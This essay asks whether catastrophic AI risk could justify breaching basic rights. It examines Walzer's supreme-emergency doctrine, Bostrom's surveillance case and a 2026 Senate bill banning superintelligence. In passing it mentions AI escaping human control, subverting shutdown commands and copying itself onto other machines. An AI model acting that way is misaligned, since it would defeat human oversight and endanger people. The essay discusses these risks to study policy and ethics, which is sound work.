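# Whether catastrophic AI risk can override basic rights as a supreme emergency

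## The claim that AI risk could justify suspending basic rights

Some researchers believe that artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and kill very large numbers of people, perhaps everyone. A danger that large raises a question philosophers and lawyers usually discuss in connection with war, which is whether an emergency can be grave enough to let a government override people's basic rights. On 2 December 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, said on the floor of the United States Senate that AI is "a national emergency" and that Congress must act on it at once.

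Sanders warned that AI smarter than human beings might threaten humanity's existence, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). He said that he was not an expert and relied on people who are. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reported that he quoted one of them, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, as putting the chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades at 10 to 20 per cent. His reasons also included lost jobs, privacy, children's well-being and democracy.

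The speech changed no law, and the Senate held no vote afterwards. Only the president can formally declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, as Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. A presidential declaration would matter much more. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the Act, Senator Gary Peters said that existing emergency powers could let the government take over communication channels, control transport and halt foreign trade, although presidents have never used most of them. Even then, the US Constitution provides no general power to suspend rights. Unlike many newer constitutions, it has no comprehensive rules for how a government may declare an emergency and which rights it may then suspend, according to Defense One's *What Trump Could Do If He Declares a State of Emergency* (2018).

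### A severe measure by ordinary legislation

Sanders wanted Congress to pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, had introduced on 23 September 2026. According to the sponsors' description in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would permanently ban any person or company from developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence". The sponsors define this as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Developers would also have to pause advanced AI work until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set rules for reviewing models. The department's officials would monitor the most advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a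 shutdown command, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

Under the bill, an individual who broke or evaded the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces the company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

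The sponsors had already changed their definition once. An earlier summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that match or exceed human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording might well have included products already on sale. The difference is serious because people could face 20 years in prison and need to know in advance what the law forbids.

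The bill is severe, but it follows the ordinary legal process. Both chambers would have to pass it, judges could review it, and the sponsors' summaries list no detention without trial, exemption from the courts or suspension of any right. According to Common Dreams' account of the speech, Sanders compared it to a health department shutting a restaurant whose food makes customers sick, which is not generally seen as overriding the owner's basic rights. Sanders had followed the same process in March 2026 with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards. The superintelligence bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, but the Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, Gioino reported.

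### Risk, rights and the floor

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or mass death. "Extinction-level" applies only to extinction. Most of the harms on Sanders's list, such as unemployment and loss of privacy, are not catastrophic in this sense.

Basic rights are the rights a person needs to live and act at all. They include life, freedom from torture and slavery, liberty, subsistence and fair process. They do not include a company's freedom to train whatever model it likes. The rights floor is the minimum set of basic rights that any regime for controlling AI must respect. It protects people both inside and outside the regime. For example, a villager has a claim under the rights floor if her clinic loses electricity because a coalition is punishing her government, even if she has never used an AI system.

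People often confuse four ways in which a right can give way. Suppose a government wants to read an AI researcher's private messages. It may limit her right to privacy under a law that requires the police to show a judge their grounds and obtain a warrant. Human rights law allows such a limitation in ordinary times if it is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and her right stays in force throughout. Now suppose the officials have no lawful ground for a warrant but read the messages anyway because they think the danger outweighs her right. If they are correct, they act permissibly, but her right still exists, so she has a complaint and perhaps a claim to an apology or compensation.

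Suspending the right to privacy is a legal act in which the state announces that it will not be bound by its full guarantee of that right for a certain period. Human rights treaties call this derogation. An excuse concerns blame. If officials illegally read people's private messages, a court may find that they did wrong but decline to punish them because they acted in fear of a catastrophe.

Sanders's bill requires only limiting rights. The override argument goes much further. It concludes that catastrophic AI risk can outweigh basic rights, making it permissible to breach the rights floor. A government might try to give this claim legal form by suspending rights, but a legally valid suspension could still be morally wrong. Even if an official deserves to be excused for a breach, that doesn't show that anyone may do the same again.

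### The override argument in six premises

1. The harm is extreme. At its worst, AI would end human life or leave people permanently without control over their future. (See "Whether an AI catastrophe would count as a supreme emergency".)

2. The harm is probable enough and near enough. Nearness, or imminence, can mean that the catastrophe itself is close or that the last chance to avert it is close. (See the same section.)

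3. Constraints yield to harm of that size. A constraint is a moral rule against treating people in certain ways even when doing so would produce better results. The political theorist Michael Walzer's doctrine of supreme emergency offers one way for constraints to yield, and threshold deontology, on which they hold until the harm passes some very high level, offers another. (See "Walzer's supreme emergency and its critics" and "Threshold deontology and the size of the stakes".)

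4. The measure is necessary and would work. No milder step would avert the harm, and this one has a good prospect of doing so. (See "Testing AI control measures against human rights law".)

5. The measure does not itself risk something as bad, such as a great-power war or a dictatorship that nobody can remove. (See "How emergency claims are abused and what restrains them".)

6. A legitimate declarer has found that the other premises hold. The declarer is the person or body whose finding brings exceptional powers into force. (See "Who may declare an AI emergency".)

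Conclusion: the measure is permissible even though it breaches the rights floor.

The argument works only if all six premises are true. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, should give the argument about a 26 per cent chance. The premises are not independent, because a worse harm makes it easier to accept that constraints yield. The figure is therefore only a guide to how quickly confidence falls when an argument needs six premises.

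Whether premises 4 and 5 hold also depends on the measure. A case for closing a data centre does not justify locking up its engineers. Hinton's estimate, even taken at face value, bears only on the probability in premise 2, not on any later premise. The same is true of Sanders's remark that he would rather be safe than sorry. It is a decent argument for caution under uncertainty, but that caution must also apply to the dangers of the measure itself.

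### The measures at issue

The table lists the measures in rough order of severity. "Compute" is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models.

| Measure | Example | Rights at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown orders and compute caps | A regulator orders a company to switch off a model or to train with less compute | Property and freedom of business; usually no basic right |
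| Secrecy of research | A government forbids scientists to publish a training method | Freedom of expression; fair process, if punishment follows without a proper hearing |
| Mass monitoring | The state watches everyone who might build or misuse a dangerous system | Privacy; liberty, where an alert leads to arrest |
| Detention or exit bans | Officials hold researchers without charge or stop them from leaving the country | Liberty and fair process |
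| Denial of goods that people abroad depend on | A coalition cuts off fuel or medicine to a state that refuses AI controls | Subsistence and life |
| Lethal force | An air force bombs a data centre with its staff inside | Life |

The order is debatable near the bottom, since a long embargo on medicine could kill far more people than one air strike. Milder measures can also do harm. If a hospital relies on a model to run its wards, an abrupt shutdown order endangers patients. In most cases, though, mass monitoring is the first measure to seriously threaten the rights floor, and detention without charge plainly breaches it.

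### What advocates ask for

Most proposals for AI limits fall at the mild end of that table and include no power to breach basic rights. The Sanders-Casar bill combines a ban, a pause and criminal penalties. Its sponsors also want export controls to keep other countries from building superintelligence, but these are much less severe than withholding food or medicine. The AI companies' own ideas are milder still. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* contrasts the permanent ban with OpenAI's suggestion of gradually raising limits on intelligence as safety techniques improve.

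A few people do ask for emergency powers. The New Republic essay *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* calls it reasonable to declare a national emergency, and defends using the president's war powers to take "just enough control" of the leading AI companies. That would be a drastic step, but it applies to companies, and controlling a company does not require imprisoning its staff without trial.

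Critics worry about the word "emergency" even when no power comes with it. A writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that Sanders's claim invokes no legal powers but fears a "boy who cried wolf" effect if a real AI emergency, such as a widespread cyberattack, arrives later. The same writer objects that requiring prior government approval would eliminate the best outcomes along with the worst, a loss that defenders of premise 5 would have to count. The criticism also includes a proposal to decide now how to limit government power in case someone does declare an AI emergency. That seems right whatever one thinks of Sanders's bill, because his main reason could also be used to support measures beyond a pause. If the possibility of extinction justifies a pause, and the pause fails, somebody can cite the same possibility to justify the next measure in the table.

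### Bostrom's case for extreme surveillance

The fullest argument for going much further down the table is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is not mainly about AI. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no global authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly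 harmed them.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks a lesser disaster would be enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change. His version of premise 1 is therefore easier to satisfy than one that requires an extinction-level harm.

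Bostrom's leading example is "easy nukes". Suppose anyone could have made an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Deterrence would fail, since some people do not care whether they get caught, and nobody could clear the materials out of every home. Secrecy would also fail, because other scientists would rediscover the method. The remaining option would be to intercept each attempt before it succeeds. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious and can send police or a drone. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He deliberately gives the tag an Orwellian name, the "freedom tag", as a reminder of how a government might use it.

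Bostrom writes that without universal monitoring, frightened states might turn to preventive imprisonment. They might, for example, imprison anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has a more than 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. At that threshold, 99 of every 100 prisoners would be innocent. Bostrom predicts that the public would strongly support such a policy after a few great cities had been destroyed. He does not recommend it, and in a note he mentions milder substitutes, such as barring people under weak suspicion from the necessary equipment.

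He does take seriously the idea of building the surveillance system early and leaving it on standby, because construction would take years and the warning time might be only hours or days. He concedes that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism" even if nobody intends to use the system that way. Technical safeguards might help, such as requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a more dangerous one begun in panic, and that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting anyway.

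Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against stronger surveillance and global governance. He claims only that there is a pro tanto reason for them, meaning one that other reasons may defeat, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. The policing he envisages would suppress only activities that a very large supermajority strongly condemns. In practice, he says, it might be prudent to begin with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, tighter customer checks by biotechnology suppliers and better protection for whistleblowers. These measures need not breach the rights floor.

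Bostrom's case is incomplete when measured against the six premises. He acknowledges the gap in premise 5, leaving the downsides of surveillance and world government largely to others. His support for premise 6 is weaker. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis alone is concerned, a single dominant superpower that imposed a scheme on everyone else would in theory be enough. Such a scheme might stabilise the world, but it gives the people subjected to it no reason to accept the superpower's finding that an emergency exists.

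His argument also applies only partly to AI. He proposes universal surveillance as a remedy for technologies that let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. AI would fit that description if it gave ordinary people the means to make a deadly virus. But Bostrom classes a race to build superintelligence with cases in which a few powerful actors have incentives to take terrible risks. In those cases, he doubts that watching citizens would help, and he thinks it about as plausible that stronger domestic policing would make matters worse as that it would help. He instead proposes effective global governance, which would have to restrain the states and companies running the race.

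## Walzer's supreme emergency and its critics

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that a government at war may deliberately kill innocent people to prevent a catastrophe, but only in what he calls a supreme emergency. His doctrine is the best-known defence of premise 3, that constraints yield to a large enough harm.

Walzer starts from the right of noncombatants not to be attacked, which they hold whether or not the army facing them has a just cause. He then considers what a government should do when respecting that right might mean losing a just war. It could ignore the right altogether, or claim more freedom of action the more just its cause is, which Walzer calls the sliding scale. It could also respect the right whatever the consequences, or respect it until a catastrophe is imminent and then override it.

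Walzer rejects the sliding scale, on which a government gains more licence to violate rights as the stakes rise, because it gradually erodes those rights and because soldiers who merely believe in their cause will use it to defend terrible acts. He also finds it implausible that a government must let its people perish rather than break a rule. That leaves the last option, which he sums up as doing justice "unless the heavens are (really) about to fall". On this view, rising stakes give a government no licence to violate rights until catastrophe is imminent, and even then it must admit that it is breaking the rule.

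### Two conditions, both necessary

Winston Churchill described Britain's predicament in 1939 as a "supreme emergency". Walzer thinks Churchill was exaggerating for effect, but he finds a real argument in the phrase. The argument applies only when a danger is both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind".

People at war tend to forget the nature of the danger they face. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that no treaty would stop the bombing of cities, because a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has. Walzer replies that leaders say their backs are to the wall whenever they are losing. Defeat can mean a small loss of territory, an indemnity, or the murder of millions, and only a danger close to the last of these could justify attacking innocent people. He also doubts Baldwin's claim about individuals, since we often tell people that they have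 a duty to accept risks, even of death, rather than attack bystanders.

Churchill's plan for Norway failed the test of imminence. Early in 1940 he wanted to mine neutral Norway's waters to cut off Germany's supply of Swedish iron ore. Nazi Germany was a grave enough danger, but the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, and the planners were hoping for a quick victory rather than trying to avoid defeat. Walzer describes the plan as overriding rights at the first minute rather than the last. Britain laid the mines on 8 April. Germany, which had known of the plans for months, invaded Norway the next day and kept its ore supply.

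Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, reads Walzer's idea of imminence as having two requirements. The danger must be present and real, not just a feared future danger, and leaders must have no other way left to meet it. If Bellamy reads him correctly, a distant catastrophe would not count as a supreme emergency merely because the last chance to avert it was about to pass.

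### The bombing of German cities

Walzer's main case is the British bombing campaign against Germany. A directive of June 1940 required crews to identify and aim at particular targets and forbade indiscriminate bombing. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, crews received new instructions simply to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 their orders named built-up areas as the aiming points and excluded dockyards and aircraft factories. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought bombing could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943. According to Walzer, the whole campaign killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000.

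Part of the reason for the change was technical. British bombers could fly effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that, of the planes that managed to attack their target, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of it. An officer who said he was aiming at a factory could foresee that the bombs would probably destroy the surrounding streets rather than the factory. Yet Bomber Command was Britain's only offensive weapon between the summers of 1940 and 1942, when Hitler's armies were winning everywhere.

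Walzer imagines himself in power at that time and supposes that the bombers are effective only against cities, and that Germany would be much less likely to lose without such attacks. He can't know that the bombing will work, so he describes the choice as wagering a "determinate crime", the killing of innocent people, against the "immeasurable evil" of a Nazi victory. He argues that he must make the wager if he has studied the case closely, taken the best advice and looked for alternatives. He declines to put numbers on the probabilities, but he thinks the case for bombing was stronger the more certain a German victory seemed without it.

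Walzer gives no weight to revenge. Churchill assumed that Londoners wanted it, but a 1941 poll found the strongest demand for reprisal raids in rural northern areas that had barely been bombed. In central London, only 45 per cent were in favour.

In Walzer's view, the permission lapsed in the summer of 1942. That July, Churchill himself said that Russian victories and American help had opened up other ways to win. He continued the bombing anyway, and most of the German civilians it killed died after the emergency had passed. When the air force burned Dresden in 1945, the war was practically won. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, argued that attacks on cities would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer answers that winning sooner or with fewer deaths could not justify deliberately killing civilians, even if Harris's calculation was correct.

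The historical record weakens Walzer's example. Bellamy points out that Britain was never quite alone, because it had considerable help from Australia, Canada and India, and partisans were resisting Germany across Europe. Walzer himself concedes that bombing cities was not Britain's only option in late 1940, and he calls his version of the choice a "fantasy", though a morally important one. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, considers the whole bombing campaign indefensible. The doctrine could survive without this example, since a case that fits it might still arise. But if Walzer had to simplify the Second World War to find a clear case, we should be slow to believe leaders who claim to face a supreme emergency.

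### Whether an act can be both required and wrong

Walzer thinks civilians keep their full rights in an emergency even when a leader overrides them, so the leader does what the office requires and also commits murder. Walzer calls this having "dirty hands", an idea he had developed in a 1973 paper on politics. He wants some way of assigning blame, though he doesn't propose legal punishment. After the war the British government gave peerages to other famous commanders but not to Harris. Walzer sees some value in the snub because it slightly reaffirmed the rule against killing civilians. He would have preferred Churchill to tell the country plainly about the wrongs committed for its survival.

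In *Emergency ethics* (2006), an excerpt from a lecture he first gave in 1988, Walzer says that constraints "lose their grip" when our deepest values are in extreme danger, and that leaders may then weigh consequences in ways that rights normally forbid. Bellamy objects that this puts the defence of a community above the rights of individuals, which makes it very hard to distinguish from the utilitarianism Walzer rejects everywhere else. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, replies that the exemption is "tightly cabined" and fits Walzer's belief in several independent sources of moral value. Lund seems right that Walzer is consistent, because a person can care about consequences in extreme cases without thinking that they are all that ever matters.

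The Canadian philosopher Brian Orend has a different objection, that Walzer's position amounts to a right to do wrong. Primoratz makes the position seem much less paradoxical by treating a supreme emergency as an ordinary moral conflict with very high stakes. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend in order to drive an injured stranger to hospital does what she ought to, but still owes the friend an apology. Civilians bombed in a supreme emergency have the same kind of complaint, though a far more serious one.

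Christopher Toner proposes another solution in *Just War and the Supreme Emergency Exemption* (2005). He reads Walzer as saying that a supreme emergency endangers the institution of morality itself, so people committed to morality may suspend one of its rules to save the rest. This would explain why the threshold is so high, but it fits poorly with Walzer's insistence on guilt, because people who act against a suspended rule aren't breaking it. Primoratz also finds the idea of a threat to morality itself unintelligible, observing that prisoners and guards continued to think and act morally even in Nazi and Soviet camps.

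Orend treats the breach as wrong but excusable. He imagines a man who, under attack by a murderer, grabs a bystander as a human shield. The man acts wrongly, but we might excuse him if terror had overcome his judgement. Orend thinks that a country facing destruction will likewise do whatever it can to survive. Primoratz answers that governments don't decide such things in a blind panic. Committees discuss them, and if a leader behaved like a terrified animal, colleagues would send him out of the room. The British records show that the people involved deliberated before making their choice.

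Orend adds rules for a country in a supreme emergency. It should breach the constraint only as a last resort, publicly declare its intentions, appeal to the international community for help, act only to survive, and have a reasonable chance of success. He presents these as rules of prudence rather than morality, but most of them make better sense as protection for the victims, which makes them moral rules. A government that faced certain destruction and cared only about survival would try a measure with one chance in a thousand of success, and it might well keep the measure secret.

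The override argument works only if a leader who overrides basic rights acts rightly, all things considered. On Orend's account, such a leader can at most hope for forgiveness, which is not a basis for planning policy.

### Why a community should count for more than its members

Walzer admits that he finds it hard to say why a nation may kill innocent people to save itself when an individual may not. The explanation can't simply be that a nation contains more people, because then a large nation would have a wider permission than a small one, and he doubts that it does. He appeals instead to the value of communities, whose members share a way of life that they inherited and hope to pass on. He writes that we can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world where whole peoples are enslaved or massacred is "literally unbearable".

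In his lecture on emergency ethics, in a passage Primoratz quotes, Walzer says a supreme emergency threatens a community's "ongoingness". He considers the end of that ongoingness a greater loss than any we can imagine, except the destruction of humanity itself. A dying community loses its future as well as its present members, so the number of deaths doesn't measure the loss.

The Australian philosopher C.A.J. Coady asks why only states should have this permission. An insurgent group may also speak for a people in mortal danger, and huge corporations matter to many people's lives. If the permission extends to all of them, it loses the rarity that made it tolerable. Coady concludes that nobody should have it. Walzer later conceded that a non-state group might be justified in using terrorism to prevent genocide, though he thought that no recent terrorists had faced such a threat. Primoratz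 would grant the permission to peoples, with or without a state, and deny it to companies and individuals. That answers the charge of favouring states, but it doesn't explain why a people's survival should outweigh the lives of innocent outsiders.

In *Supreme Emergencies Revisited* (2006), the Israeli philosopher Daniel Statman noted that writers on supreme emergency normally assume that the threat is to a community rather than to many unconnected people, that an enemy poses it, and that the victims belong to the enemy's side. It isn't obvious why any of this should matter if the victims are innocent. A German child was no more responsible for Hitler than a French child was, and Walzer himself says that their status was the same.

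*'Supreme Emergencies', ontological holism, and rights to communal membership* contains the best reply on Walzer's behalf. On its interpretation, he values communities only because of what they do for individuals. A community forms the moral world in which its members become who they are, so each member has a very strong interest in its survival. This answers the charge that Walzer worships the state, but a problem remains. Suppose a government could save a people of 100,000 only by a measure that would kill a million others, spread so thinly across the world that no other community would end. If no number of individual deaths can outweigh the end of a community, the government seems free to go ahead, and that can't be right. The interests of the million have to count as well, which means that the number of people killed matters after all.

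### Whether an enemy could claim the same permission

In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, Waldron (2020) asks whether our enemies could invoke the idea too, and whether it requires that a whole civilisation face extinction or only a single society. The second question bears on the first because few governments could honestly claim to be defending civilisation, but many could claim to be defending their own society. Walzer is inclined, "though not without hesitation and worry", to say that a threat to one nation is enough.

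If two peoples each had good reason to fear extermination by the other, a supreme emergency might therefore permit each to attack the other's children. Walzer could reply that a country which started an unjust war can usually escape the danger by stopping, so it still has another option. That reply would exclude most aggressors, but it wouldn't resolve the case of two frightened peoples who had both been wronged.

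Sincere mistakes are much more likely. Primoratz reports an objection by the philosopher Stephen Nathanson, who notes that many Americans would have called the attacks of 11 September 2001 a supreme emergency, while Osama bin Laden's supporters probably saw Western culture as a threat to everything decent in their lives. Nathanson concludes that the ban on attacking civilians should be absolute. Primoratz replies that people can misapply any moral rule, and asks whether we could tell a people facing extermination to accept it because somebody else might abuse the precedent. This is a strong reply when a people does face extermination, but it doesn't help others judge whether that is the case.

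Waldron himself suggests that Walzer is thinking aloud about what happens, and what ought to happen, when the conditions that make ordinary restraint viable have failed, rather than proposing a change to the laws of war. Walzer's text supports this, since he says that the question in extremity is "not one of rule-making, but of rule-breaking". A government would therefore have to break the law and answer for it, because it could not cite supreme emergency as an authority the way it might cite a statute.

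### Two stricter versions

The American philosopher John Rawls accepted the exemption in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) but tied it more closely to the Nazi case. He stressed that Nazism threatened civilised life everywhere and the future of constitutional democracy. He thought Britain could justifiably have bombed cities only if it was sure of doing substantial good, a stricter condition than Walzer's wager. But he allowed that the emergency might have lasted longer than Walzer thought, until the German defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943. He condemned the bombing of Dresden and the atomic attacks on Japan.

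Primoratz goes further by replacing supreme emergency with "moral disaster", which covers only the extermination of a people or its violent expulsion from its land. Loss of political independence doesn't count. He also adds a condition that Walzer treats only briefly. Attacking civilians must be the only way to avert the disaster, and leaders must have very good evidence that the attacks would succeed and that every alternative would fail. Walzer would let leaders wager without such evidence, but Primoratz says they must desist because they would be gambling with the lives of innocent people.

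Primoratz's standard is clearer than Walzer's, and its best feature is the demand for evidence. The severity of a danger doesn't show that a particular remedy will work, and Walzer's wager makes this too easy to forget. Primoratz's list of disasters is less convincing. It includes exile but leaves out enslavement because slaves can hope for freedom. But an exiled people can also hope to return, and many people would choose exile over slavery. It is doubtful that any government could meet his standard of proof during a war. He would probably accept that, since he wants a rule "just shy of absolutism".

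Bellamy doesn't think even this small exception is needed. In his view, desperate leaders may attack military targets at greater risk to nearby civilians, so long as they don't aim at the civilians, and they will always have a better option than deliberate slaughter. But with the bombers of 1941, there was little difference between hitting a factory's neighbours on purpose and hitting them predictably. Bellamy's stronger argument is that Britain had other ways to fight.

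### What Walzer's doctrine still forbids

Walzer's doctrine, even accepted in full, permits less than the phrase "supreme emergency" suggests. Walzer says that Britain surely could not reduce the risks of fighting Nazism at the expense of innocent people, however just the struggle. The doctrine therefore does not permit a measure that only makes survival somewhat safer or easier.

On Walzer's account, a government also cannot claim a supreme emergency if it could end the danger by changing its own policy. American leaders defended the bombing of Hiroshima as the alternative to an invasion of Japan, which their advisers thought might cause a million more American casualties. Walzer replies that the United States faced this choice only because it insisted on unconditional surrender, and that it owed the Japanese an attempt at negotiation before it used the bomb. By the same reasoning, a government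 could not breach basic rights to avert a danger from its own AI programme if it could stop the programme.

Walzer also wants leaders to be highly confident that the emergency is real. In *Emergency ethics* he compares the judgement to that of a jury in a capital case, which looks for overwhelming certainty of guilt rather than a 51 per cent probability, and he warns against leaders who are "too easily overwhelmed". He lets a leader gamble on whether the remedy will work, but only once the danger itself is established.

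Finally, leaders may do whatever is militarily necessary only "so long as what we do doesn't produce an even worse disaster". Walzer explains this limit, which is close to premise 5 of the override argument, less than any other. He says that such calculations need no great precision, but a frightened government will find it much easier to picture the disaster it faces than the one it might cause. One kind of case is clear, however, because he considers the destruction of humanity worse than the end of any single community. No government may therefore seriously risk destroying humanity to save its own community. A missile strike on a foreign data centre would break this rule if it carried a real chance of general nuclear war, even if the country that launched it was right to fear for its own survival.

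## Whether an AI catastrophe would count as a supreme emergency

Walzer's doctrine requires a danger that is both horrifying and imminent. Human extinction would be worse than defeat in any war, so it easily meets the first condition. Imminence is much harder to establish, because an AI catastrophe may be decades away even if the last chance to prevent it is close. AI also differs from Nazi Germany, Walzer's main example, because there may be no enemy and the danger may never end.

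### Extinction, subjection and mass death

Walzer usually writes about the survival of a single community, but he started from the wider case of a threat to many. He quotes Churchill's warning that a German victory would be fatal to Britain and to "the independent life of every small country in Europe", and comments that the danger was a general one. He hesitated only over a threat to a single nation, so his doctrine seems to cover extinction, which would end every community at once.

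The threat of extinction changes whom an emergency measure harms. British bombers killed Germans in order to save Britons, but a government that breaches rights to prevent extinction harms some of the people it is trying to save. These victims have little to complain about only if extinction is certain without the measure, because only then would they have died anyway. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, a guard killed in a strike on a data centre loses, without his consent, a 90 per cent chance of surviving the danger.

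Permanent loss of human control is a less clear case. Walzer includes the enslavement of a people as well as its massacre, so a future in which AI systems ruled people by force would qualify. A comfortable future in which people gradually stopped making important decisions might not. Common Dreams reported that Alexandr Wang, who heads AI development at Meta, wrote in late 2026 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He is probably right, but a handover that people could reverse would be a political failure rather than anything like enslavement.

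Domination by a foreign power with far better AI might also count as a supreme emergency. In his chapter on nuclear weapons, Walzer calls it intolerable that advances in technology should put any nation at the mercy of a great power willing to menace the world. This is a lower standard than the Nazi case set, but he uses it only to defend making a nuclear threat that he hopes nobody will ever carry out.

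Mass death fits the doctrine worst. If an AI-designed virus killed hundreds of millions of people, spread evenly across the world, every community might survive, in which case the catastrophe would not count as a supreme emergency on Walzer's test. This is another reason to count individual deaths as well as the end of communities.

### A danger with no enemy

As Statman observed, writers on supreme emergency normally assume that an enemy poses the threat. In *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, Sandin (2008) asks whether the doctrine still works without one. He calls a threat antagonistic if agents with malicious intent cause it. Earthquakes and asteroids are not antagonistic, and neither are dangers that people cause without meaning harm, such as climate change, whether or not those people are to blame.

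People could cause an AI catastrophe through malice, through negligence or without fault. A dictator who used AI to exterminate a people would be an ordinary enemy. A company that lost control of a system after ignoring its engineers' warnings would be to blame, though not malicious. A company that had taken every known precaution might not be to blame. If the system itself tried to kill people, it would be natural to call it an enemy, but this would make little difference to the moral problem, which is what a government may do to people to get the system switched off. Switching it off would not in itself breach anyone's basic rights.

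Sandin tests the doctrine on a case he calls the Flu Bug Hatchery. In a poor part of the world, a group of farmers live very close to their pigs and ducks. New flu viruses easily develop there, and compelling evidence shows that an unusually contagious and deadly one is emerging. The farmers know nothing about it, and there is no time to educate them. If nobody acts, a pandemic will kill huge numbers of people and nearly wipe out our own community. The only way to stop it is to do something to the farmers that morality normally forbids, such as isolating them or force-feeding them drugs that have gruesome side effects and sometimes kill.

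The Farm People are what the philosopher Robert Nozick called innocent threats, since they endanger others through no fault of their own. The case has some basis in history. Governments have used forced removals and draconian punishments against yellow fever and plague, and some people called for harsh measures early in the AIDS epidemic. Sandin notes that quarantine is probably less effective than people think once flu is spreading widely, but that containing a virus at its source seems at least theoretically possible.

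Sandin wavers over whether Walzer's doctrine covers the Hatchery, but concludes that a version of it does. Walzer cares about the survival of a community and its values, and a flood or a disease can destroy those as thoroughly as an army can. Sandin is much more doubtful that the doctrine is defensible. He says that communities come and go, and ways of life change, without any "moral extinction". He also objects that Walzer's reasoning would let a government save a small community by killing a much larger number of people, as long as the killing didn't end another community.

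Neither objection applies to extinction. No other community would be left to carry on, and any measure short of extinction would kill fewer people.

Sandin's other objections do apply. Walzer says that in an emergency we cannot help setting ordinary constraints aside. Sandin replies that this is a claim about psychology, that not everyone is so easily overwhelmed, and that it is unclear how being overwhelmed could make an act permissible. He also asks how a government could know that its remedy would not cause a worse disaster. The scientists who built the first atomic bomb seriously considered whether it might set off a chain reaction through the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, but they could have been wrong. Urgency and confusion make such checks harder in an emergency.

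Orend holds that a country in a supreme emergency does wrong but will inevitably fight to survive. His account covers the Hatchery more easily because it depends on the urge to survive, which doesn't require an attacker. But Sandin rejects it, saying that animal instinct belongs to individuals, and a frightened individual may do better to flee the country than to save it. He also thinks Orend's rules are bad advice for people who care only about survival. If officials announce their plans, as Orend recommends, the Farm People may hide or flee and spread the virus faster. A secret appeal to a powerful neighbour may work better than a public appeal to the world.

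Sandin accepts only one of Orend's five rules as plainly prudential, the rule that officials must really aim at survival. He thinks the others are reasonable as moral rules, but that they then amount to weighing the good and bad consequences of each option. That seems to go too far. Sandin himself says it would be morally unacceptable to expose the Farm People to great risks to reduce our own risk very slightly. Someone can believe this because of what we owe the Farm People, without thinking that morality is only about producing the best total result.

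His overall conclusion is that we should be "extremely wary" of appeals to supreme emergency, especially where there is no enemy.

### Who the Farm People would be

The case of the Farm People is hard because they are the source of the danger, they don't know it, and nobody can tell them in time. A group with all three features is difficult to find when the danger comes from AI.

AI developers are a source of the danger, but they know about it. While running a laboratory that is trying to build superintelligence, Wang warned that humanity may lose control of self-improving AI. Developers can also understand and obey an order to stop, which the Farm People could not do in time. A government that can give that order and enforce it through the courts does not need to breach anyone's basic rights. If a developer defies the order, the government can lawfully arrest and try them without a supreme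 emergency.

Most users resemble the Farm People in their ignorance but contribute very little to the danger. Detaining someone for using a chatbot to plan her holidays would achieve nothing. A closer match would be someone who runs a downloaded model at home without knowing that it can copy itself to other machines. Even then, officials could probably seize the computer and explain why afterwards, without having to force-feed the owner anything. She would lose some property and privacy.

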